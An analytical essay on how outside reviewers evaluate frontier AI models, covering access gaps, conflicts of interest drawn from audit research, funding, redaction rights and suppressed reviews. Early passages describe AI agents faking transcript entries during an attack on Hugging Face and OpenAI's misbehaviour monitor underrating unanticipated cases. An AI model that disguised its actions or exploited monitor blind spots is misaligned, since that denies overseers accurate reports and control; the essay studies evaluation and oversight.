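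Outside reviewers also can't see facts that nobody inside the company has. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model. METR could not question the model, and OpenAI said it had encrypted it and locked out its own researchers too. While the model was locked, nobody could test whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR and OpenAI might both have missed a more skilful one.

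Sometimes a test stops before it reaches the limit of what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute let GPT-5.5 use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt to break into a simulated company network. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute observed that performance was still improving as the model approached the token limit. The one-in-ten success rate therefore applies only to that limit, and an attacker who could pay for more tokens might succeed more often.

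When measurements are missing, a reviewer's report of "no evidence" of a danger can mislead. OpenAI wrote that it had no current evidence that GPT-5.5 had the tendencies or long-range autonomy needed to sabotage its research. How reassuring this is depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice such evidence, which it tried to measure in part. OpenAI uses an automated monitor to rate its agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and its staff mainly review the 3s and 4s. To see how the monitor would handle a kind of misbehaviour nobody had anticipated, OpenAI took known serious cases and removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the cases at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3, so staff might never have looked at most of them. OpenAI said it was building extra checks for unusual cases with low ratings. A reviewer who repeated the "no evidence" statement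 without this result would leave out the best available guide to how reassuring the statement is.

### What a reviewer can do about a gap

A reviewer should at least state the gap beside the finding it affects. Someone who reads only the summary will miss a note on page 40 that the developer supplied an earlier version. Casper and colleagues concluded in 2024 that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had. Charnock and colleagues have since proposed a shorthand of three access levels, from black-box queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

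If a reviewer cannot check a fact, it can ask the developer for an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave METR were unredacted, and METR reported this and added that it had noticed no sign of redaction. An attestation makes clear who is to blame if the statement is false, but it does not protect against honest mistakes. For example, whoever at Anthropic misinformed METR about Opus 4's training might have signed the same answer in good faith.

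If a developer attests that it has shared "all relevant transcripts", it has decided for itself what is relevant. "These are all the transcripts that matched this search between these dates" is a better attestation, because a later investigator could prove it wrong.

When there is too much material to read, a random sample can show how much of it is missing. METR picked 100 messages at random from the main board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but it could see only a bit over 90% of that activity because many transcripts had pieces missing. A sample of 100 is enough for this kind of claim because, by the rule of three, a reviewer who traced all 100 messages could be fairly confident that no more than about 3% of the messages on the board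 were untraceable.

A reviewer can't use a sample to learn about material that was never in the collection. Some agents had shared files through outside services, which no sample of the board's messages could have revealed. METR had to search the transcripts for mentions of other channels, and judged that those channels carried a small minority of the communication.

Sometimes a reviewer should decline to reach a conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. OpenAI released the model anyway, which it was free to do, so declining may have no effect on the launch. Readers may also mistake a reviewer's silence for approval. A reviewer should therefore name the claim it will not endorse and the evidence that would change its mind. For GPT-5.5, that evidence would have come from another attack by the institute's experts on a working copy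 of the final safeguards.

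## Do reviewers report less when the company pays or chooses them?

In most industries, the company under review hires and pays the reviewer and decides whether to hire them again the next year, so a reviewer may have a reason to leave alarming findings out of the report. The best evidence on how this affects honesty comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit rules for about half of a group of industrial plants, then compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

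### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to cause heavy pollution. The plants in the trial were mostly textile factories, and each had to hire a private audit firm. The auditors had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and send a report to the plant and the regulator.

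The existing safeguards limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, whereas a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use against anyone and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

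The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a random half of them, the researchers introduced four new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, initially 45,000 rupees, whatever they reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
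- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants that were still under the old rules. One of the pollutants they measured was particulate matter, the fine particles in chimney gas. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. The auditors had also put a suspicious number of readings just under the limit:

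| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors working under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to near 5%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules. The same firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed, so the improvement was not just a result of more honest firms volunteering for the new system.

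Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Some of the difference is due to a few extremely high readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the highest readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

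The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where inspectors found it at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to cost them a lot of money. AI developers seldom face a comparable penalty for an unfavourable review.

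### Which rule did the work?

The trial cannot show which of the measures (random assignment, the central pool, the repeat checks or the pay for accuracy) made auditors more honest, because the researchers introduced them all together. They had too few plants to test each one separately.

Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the rules would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but left the fee at 24,000 rupees, the auditors still could not have afforded to take the measurements. And if auditors had received a higher fee without any checks, they could have kept the extra money or shared it with the plant.

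The higher fee alone did not make honest auditing profitable. An auditor who started taking real measurements spent about 26,000 rupees more per plant but earned only about 21,000 more on average. Something else must have persuaded most auditors to do the work, such as fear that the regulator would drop those whose readings failed the checks.

When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old rules. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time, so the researchers had no comparison group for the bonus alone. Repeat checks may also help, because an auditor who expects someone to repeat a measurement has a reason to get it right whoever is paying. The researchers found tentative evidence of this under the old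 rules, where audit firms reported more accurately after the colleges had checked one of their clients, even though the plants were still choosing and paying them.

Some of the false readings were probably not meant to favour the client. At plants under the old rules, the colleges found more very low particulate readings than the auditors had reported, so auditors had made some clean plants look dirtier than they were. An auditor who wanted to please a client would have reported the low number. The researchers attribute this to auditors saving money by writing down a figure just under the limit instead of measuring. An AI evaluator with four days to test a model could also produce a poor report without favouring anyone.

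The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial provides little evidence about a pool that the audited companies finance and control. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

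Gujarat's regulator reformed its audit system in 2015 and issued guidelines requiring auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network. 3ie (2019), which supported the trial, reports that the regulator also followed the recommendation to pay auditors a fee set in advance. Neither source is disinterested, but their accounts indicate that a regulator can adopt these rules outside an experiment.

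### Accountants who believe their own numbers

Auditors in Gujarat who wrote down readings they had never taken must have known they were being dishonest. AI evaluators face more judgement calls. An evaluator might read 1,000 transcripts, find three in which a model seems to mislead its user, and have to decide whether these are a warning or a misunderstanding, and whether they belong in the summary or an appendix. An evaluator who wants to keep the client could favour the appendix without noticing that motive's influence.

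Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared people's public and private judgements to test whether those with a conflict of interest know they are biased. Being affiliated with someone who had an interest in the answer easily influenced people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their public and private judgements were consistent, so the researchers concluded that people believed their own biased assessments.

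This experiment studied affiliation in general, and real auditors have more at stake. They can lose a client by being too strict, or their career if they are caught being too lenient, so the bias could be larger or smaller in practice. But if the bias works the same way in auditors, an evaluator's sincere assurance that the developer's money made no difference is weak evidence, because a biased evaluator would say the same.

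Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They developed the idea after a series of American financial scandals to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in an earlier article, "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits", that people cannot control such biases even when they try. According to Martin's summary of the article, they also thought that disclosing a conflict would do little good, because investors do not know how much to discount an auditor's opinion and auditors who have disclosed a conflict may become more biased. They thought stricter accounting standards would not help much either, because very little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement.

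Disclosure has the same weakness in AI. METR disclosed that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its Frontier Risk Report, but readers can't tell how much more critical the report would otherwise have been.

The Gujarat trial gives some reason to be more optimistic than these psychologists. The same audit firms improved a lot under new rules, which they could not have done if close ties to clients made impartiality impossible. But those auditors visited each plant for only about three days a year and measured things that a college could remeasure. An evaluator who spends months inside an AI company will form closer ties to it and make more judgements that nobody can easily check.

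### Credit ratings and reputation

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, an arrangement called "issuer-pays". Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies suggesting that this arrangement affects the ratings.

In one study, Griffin and Tang examined a single rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt that banks sell to investors. Customers paid for ratings from a team oriented towards winning business, and a separate surveillance team monitored those ratings internally. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted which ratings the agency would later downgrade.

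Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in skill alone would not obviously explain why the gap grew with the amount of business. However, this was not a randomised trial, and the companies that bring an agency the most business may also be harder to rate.

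Reputation gives auditors a reason to report honestly even when the company pays or chooses them. A company gains nothing from a favourable report if nobody trusts the auditor, so an honest auditor should be able to charge more. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy were paid more. They think reputation restrains auditors more in industries with only a few large auditors, but that recent American history suggests it is not enough without a regulator, even in very concentrated markets.

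AI evaluation is a small field in which people know each other's work, so reputation probably matters a lot. METR's influence depends almost entirely on whether people believe it. But a reputation for accuracy depends on someone being able to discover mistakes. Most of the evidence METR sees is confidential, and if it wrongly cleared a model, the public might not find out unless there was an accident.

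### Who pays for AI evaluations

METR gets most of its money from donations. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), it announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months. The donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR also lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR's *Why donate?* says that independent funding helps it keep its research accurate.

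METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work at the leading ones. It used to be less strict. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

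She also mentioned the free model access that companies give METR, which has continued. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but it relied on free credits from OpenAI to read the transcripts. The credits didn't enrich anyone at METR, but without them it would have had to find the money elsewhere or leave much more of the material unread.

A company has more influence over an evaluator through access to its systems than through free credits. If a foundation stops supporting METR, another funder can take its place, but only OpenAI can let METR read OpenAI's internal transcripts. An evaluator who embarrasses a developer may worry about losing access to its next model, much as a strict auditor in Gujarat might have worried about losing a client. METR's pay does not depend on its findings, as in the Gujarat trial, but a company can refuse to be evaluated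 by METR, whereas companies in the trial could not refuse their assigned auditors.

Evaluators also have personal ties to the companies. METR recently hired Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from Google DeepMind, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*, and other staff have worked at OpenAI. Such hires give METR knowledge that is very hard to get from outside, but they may also leave an evaluator reviewing friends' work or owning shares in a former employer. Anthropic bans evaluators from holding its equity, but the ban doesn't address friendships or an evaluator's hope of getting a well-paid job at the company later.

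Some critics doubt that METR is independent, because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. One of these critics is David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI. Xataka reports that several of METR's donors have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes the dangers of AI very seriously. One of the movement's founders, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Xataka adds that this does not mean the Amodei family funds METR.

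These ties could bias METR in either direction. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming reports, while friends at Anthropic might prefer reassuring ones. METR has agreed three times that Anthropic's models posed very little risk, which suggests it doesn't exaggerate danger to please its donors. It may still be too gentle with Anthropic, but that is less likely because it harshly criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

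### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page. Epoch AI's work for OpenAI caused a dispute in January 2025.

OpenAI paid Epoch to create FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems for testing AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of them, far more than any earlier model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems then learned that OpenAI had funded the project and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, said that Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch had been wrong not to be more open with the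 contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems.

OpenAI's money had bought it the answers to a test its models would later take, and a period of silence about the arrangement. Nobody showed that Epoch had changed a score or that OpenAI had broken its promise. Looking for bias in Epoch's published results would have missed the problem, which was in the contract. Epoch's remedy resembled the repeat checks in Gujarat. It kept a set of problems hidden from OpenAI to check whether a model did much worse on unfamiliar questions.

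### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay a company to evaluate its models from the inside. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work, which would include attacking the models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

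Accenture already had a lot of other business with Anthropic. In late 2025 Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, effectively a joint venture, to help large companies adopt its Claude models. Accenture planned to train 30,000 consultants to promote Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code.

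The evaluation fee may therefore be the smaller conflict of interest. Suppose Faculty finds that Claude Code sometimes hides its mistakes from the engineers using it. If Faculty publishes this, companies may delay buying Claude, and Accenture's consultants may lose work installing it. Accenture would have this reason to be discreet even if a charity paid for the evaluation.

Accenture made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days before its 2025 deal with Anthropic, so it depends less on Claude's success. If customers switched to an OpenAI model, Accenture could help them install it. But it would lose business if customers became wary of AI in general, so it still has little reason to publicise a danger that all the leading models share.

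The Straits Times reported that more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter, published on the day of the announcement, calling for a bar on evaluators that do significant other business with the leading AI companies. That rule would exclude Accenture. It is less clear whether Accenture would violate Anthropic's own ban on financial or operational dependence. Accenture has many other clients, but as the biggest user of Claude Code, it arguably depends on Anthropic in its daily operations.

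Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's evaluation work itself because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture may evaluate other developers and Anthropic may bring in other evaluators. Anthropic also said that it remained responsible for the safety of its models, and that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would be useful.

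Urgency is a reasonable excuse for paying directly, since no pooled fund existed and setting one up could take a long time. It is a weaker excuse for choosing a business partner, because Anthropic could have paid a firm that does not sell Claude, though it might have struggled to find one with enough suitable staff.

Anthropic was also discussing a similar role for METR, which would use its own money. This could allow a useful comparison, like the one Strobl and Xia made between rating agencies. If Faculty and METR assessed the same model with the same access, and wrote their reports without seeing each other's, readers could see whether the paid evaluator left out more bad news. One comparison would prove little, because the two organisations have different skills. A consistent pattern over several models would be more persuasive, especially if the differences were largest on findings that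 could hurt sales.

### Pooled funds

In a pooled system, several developers would pay into one fund that hires the evaluators, so no developer could cut an evaluator's pay because of a bad report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money," in an article also published by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Evaluators need a viable business model, and a fund with guaranteed income could give them one.

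The developers could easily afford the fund. Anthropic has promised at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, which is more than METR would raise in a year at its recent pace. Keeping the fund out of the developers' control would be harder. If they appointed its managers, they could collectively favour lenient evaluators, and each developer would know that the same evaluator might review its own models next. An effective fund would need trustees whom the developers could not remove, and contributions fixed several years ahead so that no company could punish the fund by leaving.

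A simpler reform is to make the developer pay before the evaluator starts. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the credit-rating agencies to agree to a similar arrangement. Payment in advance requires no new institution. It stops a developer from withholding the fee when it dislikes the result, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time.

More money would also not immediately produce more evaluators. METR has raised money successfully but struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard. The people it needs could usually work for an AI company instead, and METR's founder has complained about the "skyrocketing" pay there. A pooled fund could offer higher salaries, but it takes years to train someone who can judge whether a company's monitoring system would catch a deceptive model.

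### Random assignment

Random assignment would prevent a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, but it would be harder to arrange for AI than it was in Gujarat. There, 42 audit firms took part in the trial's first year, and any of them could measure the same pollutants with the same methods. AI has only a handful of experienced evaluators, and they specialise. If METR were randomly assigned a review of biological weapons risks, its report would be independent but poor, because METR lacks the expertise. Limiting the draw to qualified organisations might leave only two.

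Changing evaluators often would also waste what they had learned about a company. METR noticed that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report left out a condition from the 2025 one, an omission a new evaluator might have missed. Duflo and colleagues suggested that where auditors need time to learn about a client, as in financial accounting, a regulator might assign them for longer than a year.

For AI, an outside body could assign an evaluator to a developer for perhaps three years, well before any model was ready. The evaluator would have time to learn the company's systems and sign confidentiality agreements, so the assignment wouldn't have to delay a launch. But after three years, the evaluator might have formed the close ties that worry Moore and colleagues.

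Even without a lottery, someone other than the developer's management could choose the reviewer. Anthropic, for example, could let its Long-Term Benefit Trust pick the reviewer as well as request the review. The trust is further from the people who want to launch the next model, though it is not completely separate from Anthropic.

### Government payment

A government can pay evaluators without asking developers for anything, and it can pass laws that give evaluators access. The UK AI Security Institute, the best-known government evaluator, is publicly funded but still relied on OpenAI's cooperation when it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards.

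Governments also have their own interests. They may want their country's AI companies to succeed, or dislike a particular company. An evaluator that depends on one government for its income may hesitate to contradict it, just as one that depends on a developer may hesitate to criticise the developer. Governments also tend to hire slowly and pay far less than AI companies, which makes it hard to recruit experts.

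Large-scale federal funding looks unlikely in the United States for now. Formosa Deportiva reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and encouraged companies to find their own outside evaluators. METR combines donations with smaller government contracts, so no single funder can easily close it down. But donations depend on a few wealthy people and foundations staying interested.

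### Repeat checks

The repeat checks would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the same model. Neither the first evaluator nor the developer should know in advance which tests the second evaluator will rerun. This would work for anything with a score, such as how often a model completes a cyberattack, but less well for judging whether a safety argument is convincing, because two honest experts may disagree.

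Paying evaluators for accuracy is harder because someone has to know the right answer. In Gujarat, the colleges could measure it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist Rahman, in which the monitor's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, the fund paying the evaluators could occasionally give them a model with a hidden fault, like the ones Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench, and pay a bonus to those who found it and reported it plainly.

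A planted fault would test an evaluator's skill more directly than its willingness to upset a client, because the evaluator might guess that the model was a test and that nobody would mind bad news. To test honesty as well, the fund would have to make the test look like a normal review of a real product, and the developer would have to cooperate without telling the evaluator.

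## Who decides what the public may read?

An evaluator that finds a serious flaw in a model can warn the public only if its agreement with the developer lets it publish. Developers usually keep some power over the finished report, even when someone else pays the evaluator, because the report draws on facts the evaluator promised to keep confidential.

### Approval, redaction, delay and silent exit

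Suppose an evaluator discovers that a developer's monitoring software misses half of the dangerous actions its AI agents take. If the developer has a right of approval, the evaluator can't publish anything until the developer accepts the whole text. The developer could refuse outright. It could also suggest replacing "misses half" with "has room for improvement" as a fairer description, and the evaluator would know that agreeing was the quickest way to publish.

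If the developer had only the right to redact, it could delete the figure of one half and the description of the software. Readers would then have to take the evaluator's word that the monitoring was inadequate.

A developer with a right to delay publication can make a report much less useful without changing a word. Reviews already arrive late even when nobody is stalling. On 5 November 2026, METR published its opinion of the risks from models that Anthropic had in mid-July. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, so a right to delay the review by another month would have let the company keep METR's opinion from investors until after the sale.

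A developer that can withdraw from an assessment without the public ever hearing of it hardly needs a right to approve the text, since it can threaten to withdraw unless the evaluator changes it. In METR's pilot, companies could no longer withdraw silently once they had approved the release of their information.

### The negotiations of October 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

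The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Reuters also saw a contract with wording that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. AI companies already use this wording with certain evaluators, and technology companies put similar terms in most of their contracts. How much the terms restrict an evaluator depends on what counts as confidential. If that means only source code and customer data, the evaluator can still publish nearly everything that matters, but if it includes whatever the evaluator learned during the visit, the company has something close to a right to approve what gets published.

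Anthropic replied that Reuters had not accurately described all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

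Reuters' sources were anonymous and described bargaining positions, which are often more extreme than the final agreements. But Anthropic confirmed part of their account in its reply, acknowledging that it wanted approval over newcomers' reports. OpenAI's reply is harder to reconcile with their account, unless the company's position had changed since 5 October or "strict editorial control" meant something less than approving the whole text. A few days later, according to Reuters, Anthropic announced that METR would not need its approval to publish but that evaluators with the least access would.

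Anthropic treats new evaluators differently because they are still learning how its models operate, which makes them more likely to misread the data or reveal a secret by accident. But Anthropic could prevent both problems by commenting on drafts and redacting secrets, without having the power to stop publication. New evaluators are also the least able to resist pressure, because few people would notice if their reports never appeared.

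Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies' control over access also gives them leverage over what evaluators report. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter in which evaluators asked for protection from retaliation and control of their findings.

### Good reasons to withhold information

Some facts should stay out of a public report whoever wrote it. If an evaluator printed the exact wording that got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, criminals could copy it. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of the federal industry department (ISED), Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators withhold test questions whose answers would help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, as well as methods of getting past safeguards. They could instead describe how they built and checked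 the test, and perhaps make up some harmless sample questions.

The institute also wants evaluators to withhold a large share of their ordinary test questions, because developers may end up training later models on any that become public.

Trade secrets deserve protection too. Companies would stop inviting evaluators if rivals could learn from the evaluations how they trained their best models, so evaluators take their own precautions. METR (2026) sorts information about models, its relationships with AI companies, and its funding into six levels of confidentiality.

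The hardest disputes are about facts that are both trade secrets and the best evidence of danger. METR found in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. It gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said that as a result the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal", according to ETV Bharat.

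Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

He may be right about the roadmap. If AI is speeding up AI research, instructions for making that happen are more dangerous than an ordinary trade secret. But keeping them secret also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and readers can't tell how much Anthropic would have redacted if safety had been the only concern. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure about it. Other experts' opinions are most useful when the evidence is this uncertain.

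One solution would be to let a few more people read the full text. The Canadian institute suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers themselves. A government institute that read all 100 pages could say whether it agreed with METR without giving rivals the roadmap.

Cotra argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but in her view they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence would show which evaluators are competent and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. She accepts some limits. Her own team's report on the Hugging Face attack has an appendix on its methods but leaves out the instructions the team gave its AI agents.

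Redaction rights did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic. In November it wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Counting redactions is a poor way to judge how much a developer has withheld, because it can leave evidence out without redacting it. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the automated research section of its February 2026 risk report. But METR noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, which Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest of that evidence.

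### Suppressed reviews and softened reviews

Simple arithmetic shows how much information readers lose when a developer suppresses a bad review, and how much they lose when an evaluator tones one down. Suppose 30 out of 100 developers have a model with a serious flaw, and a reviewer finds 80% of the flaws and never raises a false alarm.

If all 100 commission a review, the reviewer finds 24 of the 30 flaws and misses six. The six models with missed flaws and the 70 sound models all get clean reviews, so the chance that a model with a clean review has a flaw is 6 in 76, or about 8%. That chance stays the same if developers suppress all 24 bad reviews, because suppression doesn't change which models get clean ones.

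Suppression changes what readers should conclude when they see no review. Suppose that half of the developers, chosen at random, commission reviews, and that the bad reviews vanish:

| What happened | Flawed models | Sound models | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer published a clean review | 3 | 35 | 8% |
| The developer suppressed a bad review | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| The developer never commissioned a review | 15 | 35 | 30% |

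The public sees nothing from 62 developers, 27 of which have a flawed model, so the chance that a silent developer's model is flawed is about 44%. This is unfair to the 35 developers that have a sound model and never commissioned a review, because readers cannot distinguish them from the 12 that are hiding something.

Now suppose each developer must announce every review when it begins. If an announced review never appears, readers know the reviewer found a flaw, since every clean review gets published. For developers that announced nothing, readers go back to their original estimate of 30%.

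Softening does a different kind of harm. Suppose all 100 developers commission reviews and publish them on time, but they pressure the reviewer into reporting only half of the flaws it finds. It now reports 12 of the 30 flaws, or 40%. The other 18 flawed models get clean reviews along with the 70 sound ones, so the chance of a flaw after a clean review rises to 0.18/0.88, or about 20%. The reviewer knew about the flaw in 12 of those 18 cases.

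Announcing the reviews at the start would do nothing about this, because every promised review appears. Readers who don't know about the pressure will still believe the risk is 8%. If they find out, they will trust all clean reviews less, including the 70 that are correct. An announcement rule could also make softening more common, because a developer that can no longer withhold a bad review unnoticed has more reason to argue about its wording.

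Softening in a report would be harder for readers to spot than a missing flaw. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave them feedback that went beyond redactions, and Redwood says they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some edits may have made the report more accurate. But changing the emphasis can also move a worrying fact from the first page to the tenth, and readers see only the final version.

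The investigators stood by their findings, and METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report said so. According to Reuters, the investigators also admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The worry was reasonable, since a harsh report might leave the next incident without an outside investigation. The same pressure could also turn the 8% into 20%, though nobody has shown that it made this report misleading.

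### When silence is bad news

Economists have an argument that suppressing poor results should fail. Suppose ten developers each have a different safety score from 1 to 10, which they can publish or keep private. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each developer has the average score of 5.5, so everyone with a 6 or more gains by publishing. Readers then work out that the remaining developers average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 publish too. The developer with a 3 publishes next, then the one with a 2, until only the developer with a 1 is silent and readers can infer its score.

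In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, about sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. If it applied fully to AI, nobody would need to force developers to publish anything. But it depends on several conditions, and AI reviews meet few of them.

Readers must know that a developer has a result to publish if they are to learn much from its silence. If only five of the 100 developers in the earlier example commissioned reviews, and the bad reviews went unpublished, the chance that a developer's silence hid a flaw would be about 31%, barely more than the 30% that readers started with. A developer could then hide a bad review with almost no harm to its reputation. An announcement would remove the protection that a silent exit gives developers.

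Publication must also face few obstacles, or silence may have an innocent explanation. A developer might withhold a favourable report because it would reveal a trade secret. Evaluators also run out of time or lose staff. If one in ten clean reviews never appeared for such reasons, about 78% of the announced reviews that went missing would have found a flaw, instead of all of them. A missing review would still be alarming, but a developer with a bad result would have an excuse. The excuse would be weaker if the evaluator could say publicly why the review had stopped.

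The argument also depends on developers being able to hide their scores but not change them. A developer that can soften a report can make a 3 look like a 6. Finally, the argument depends on readers being suspicious when a company publishes no outside review. Someone choosing a chatbot is unlikely to wonder why there is none, and a busy official may not either.

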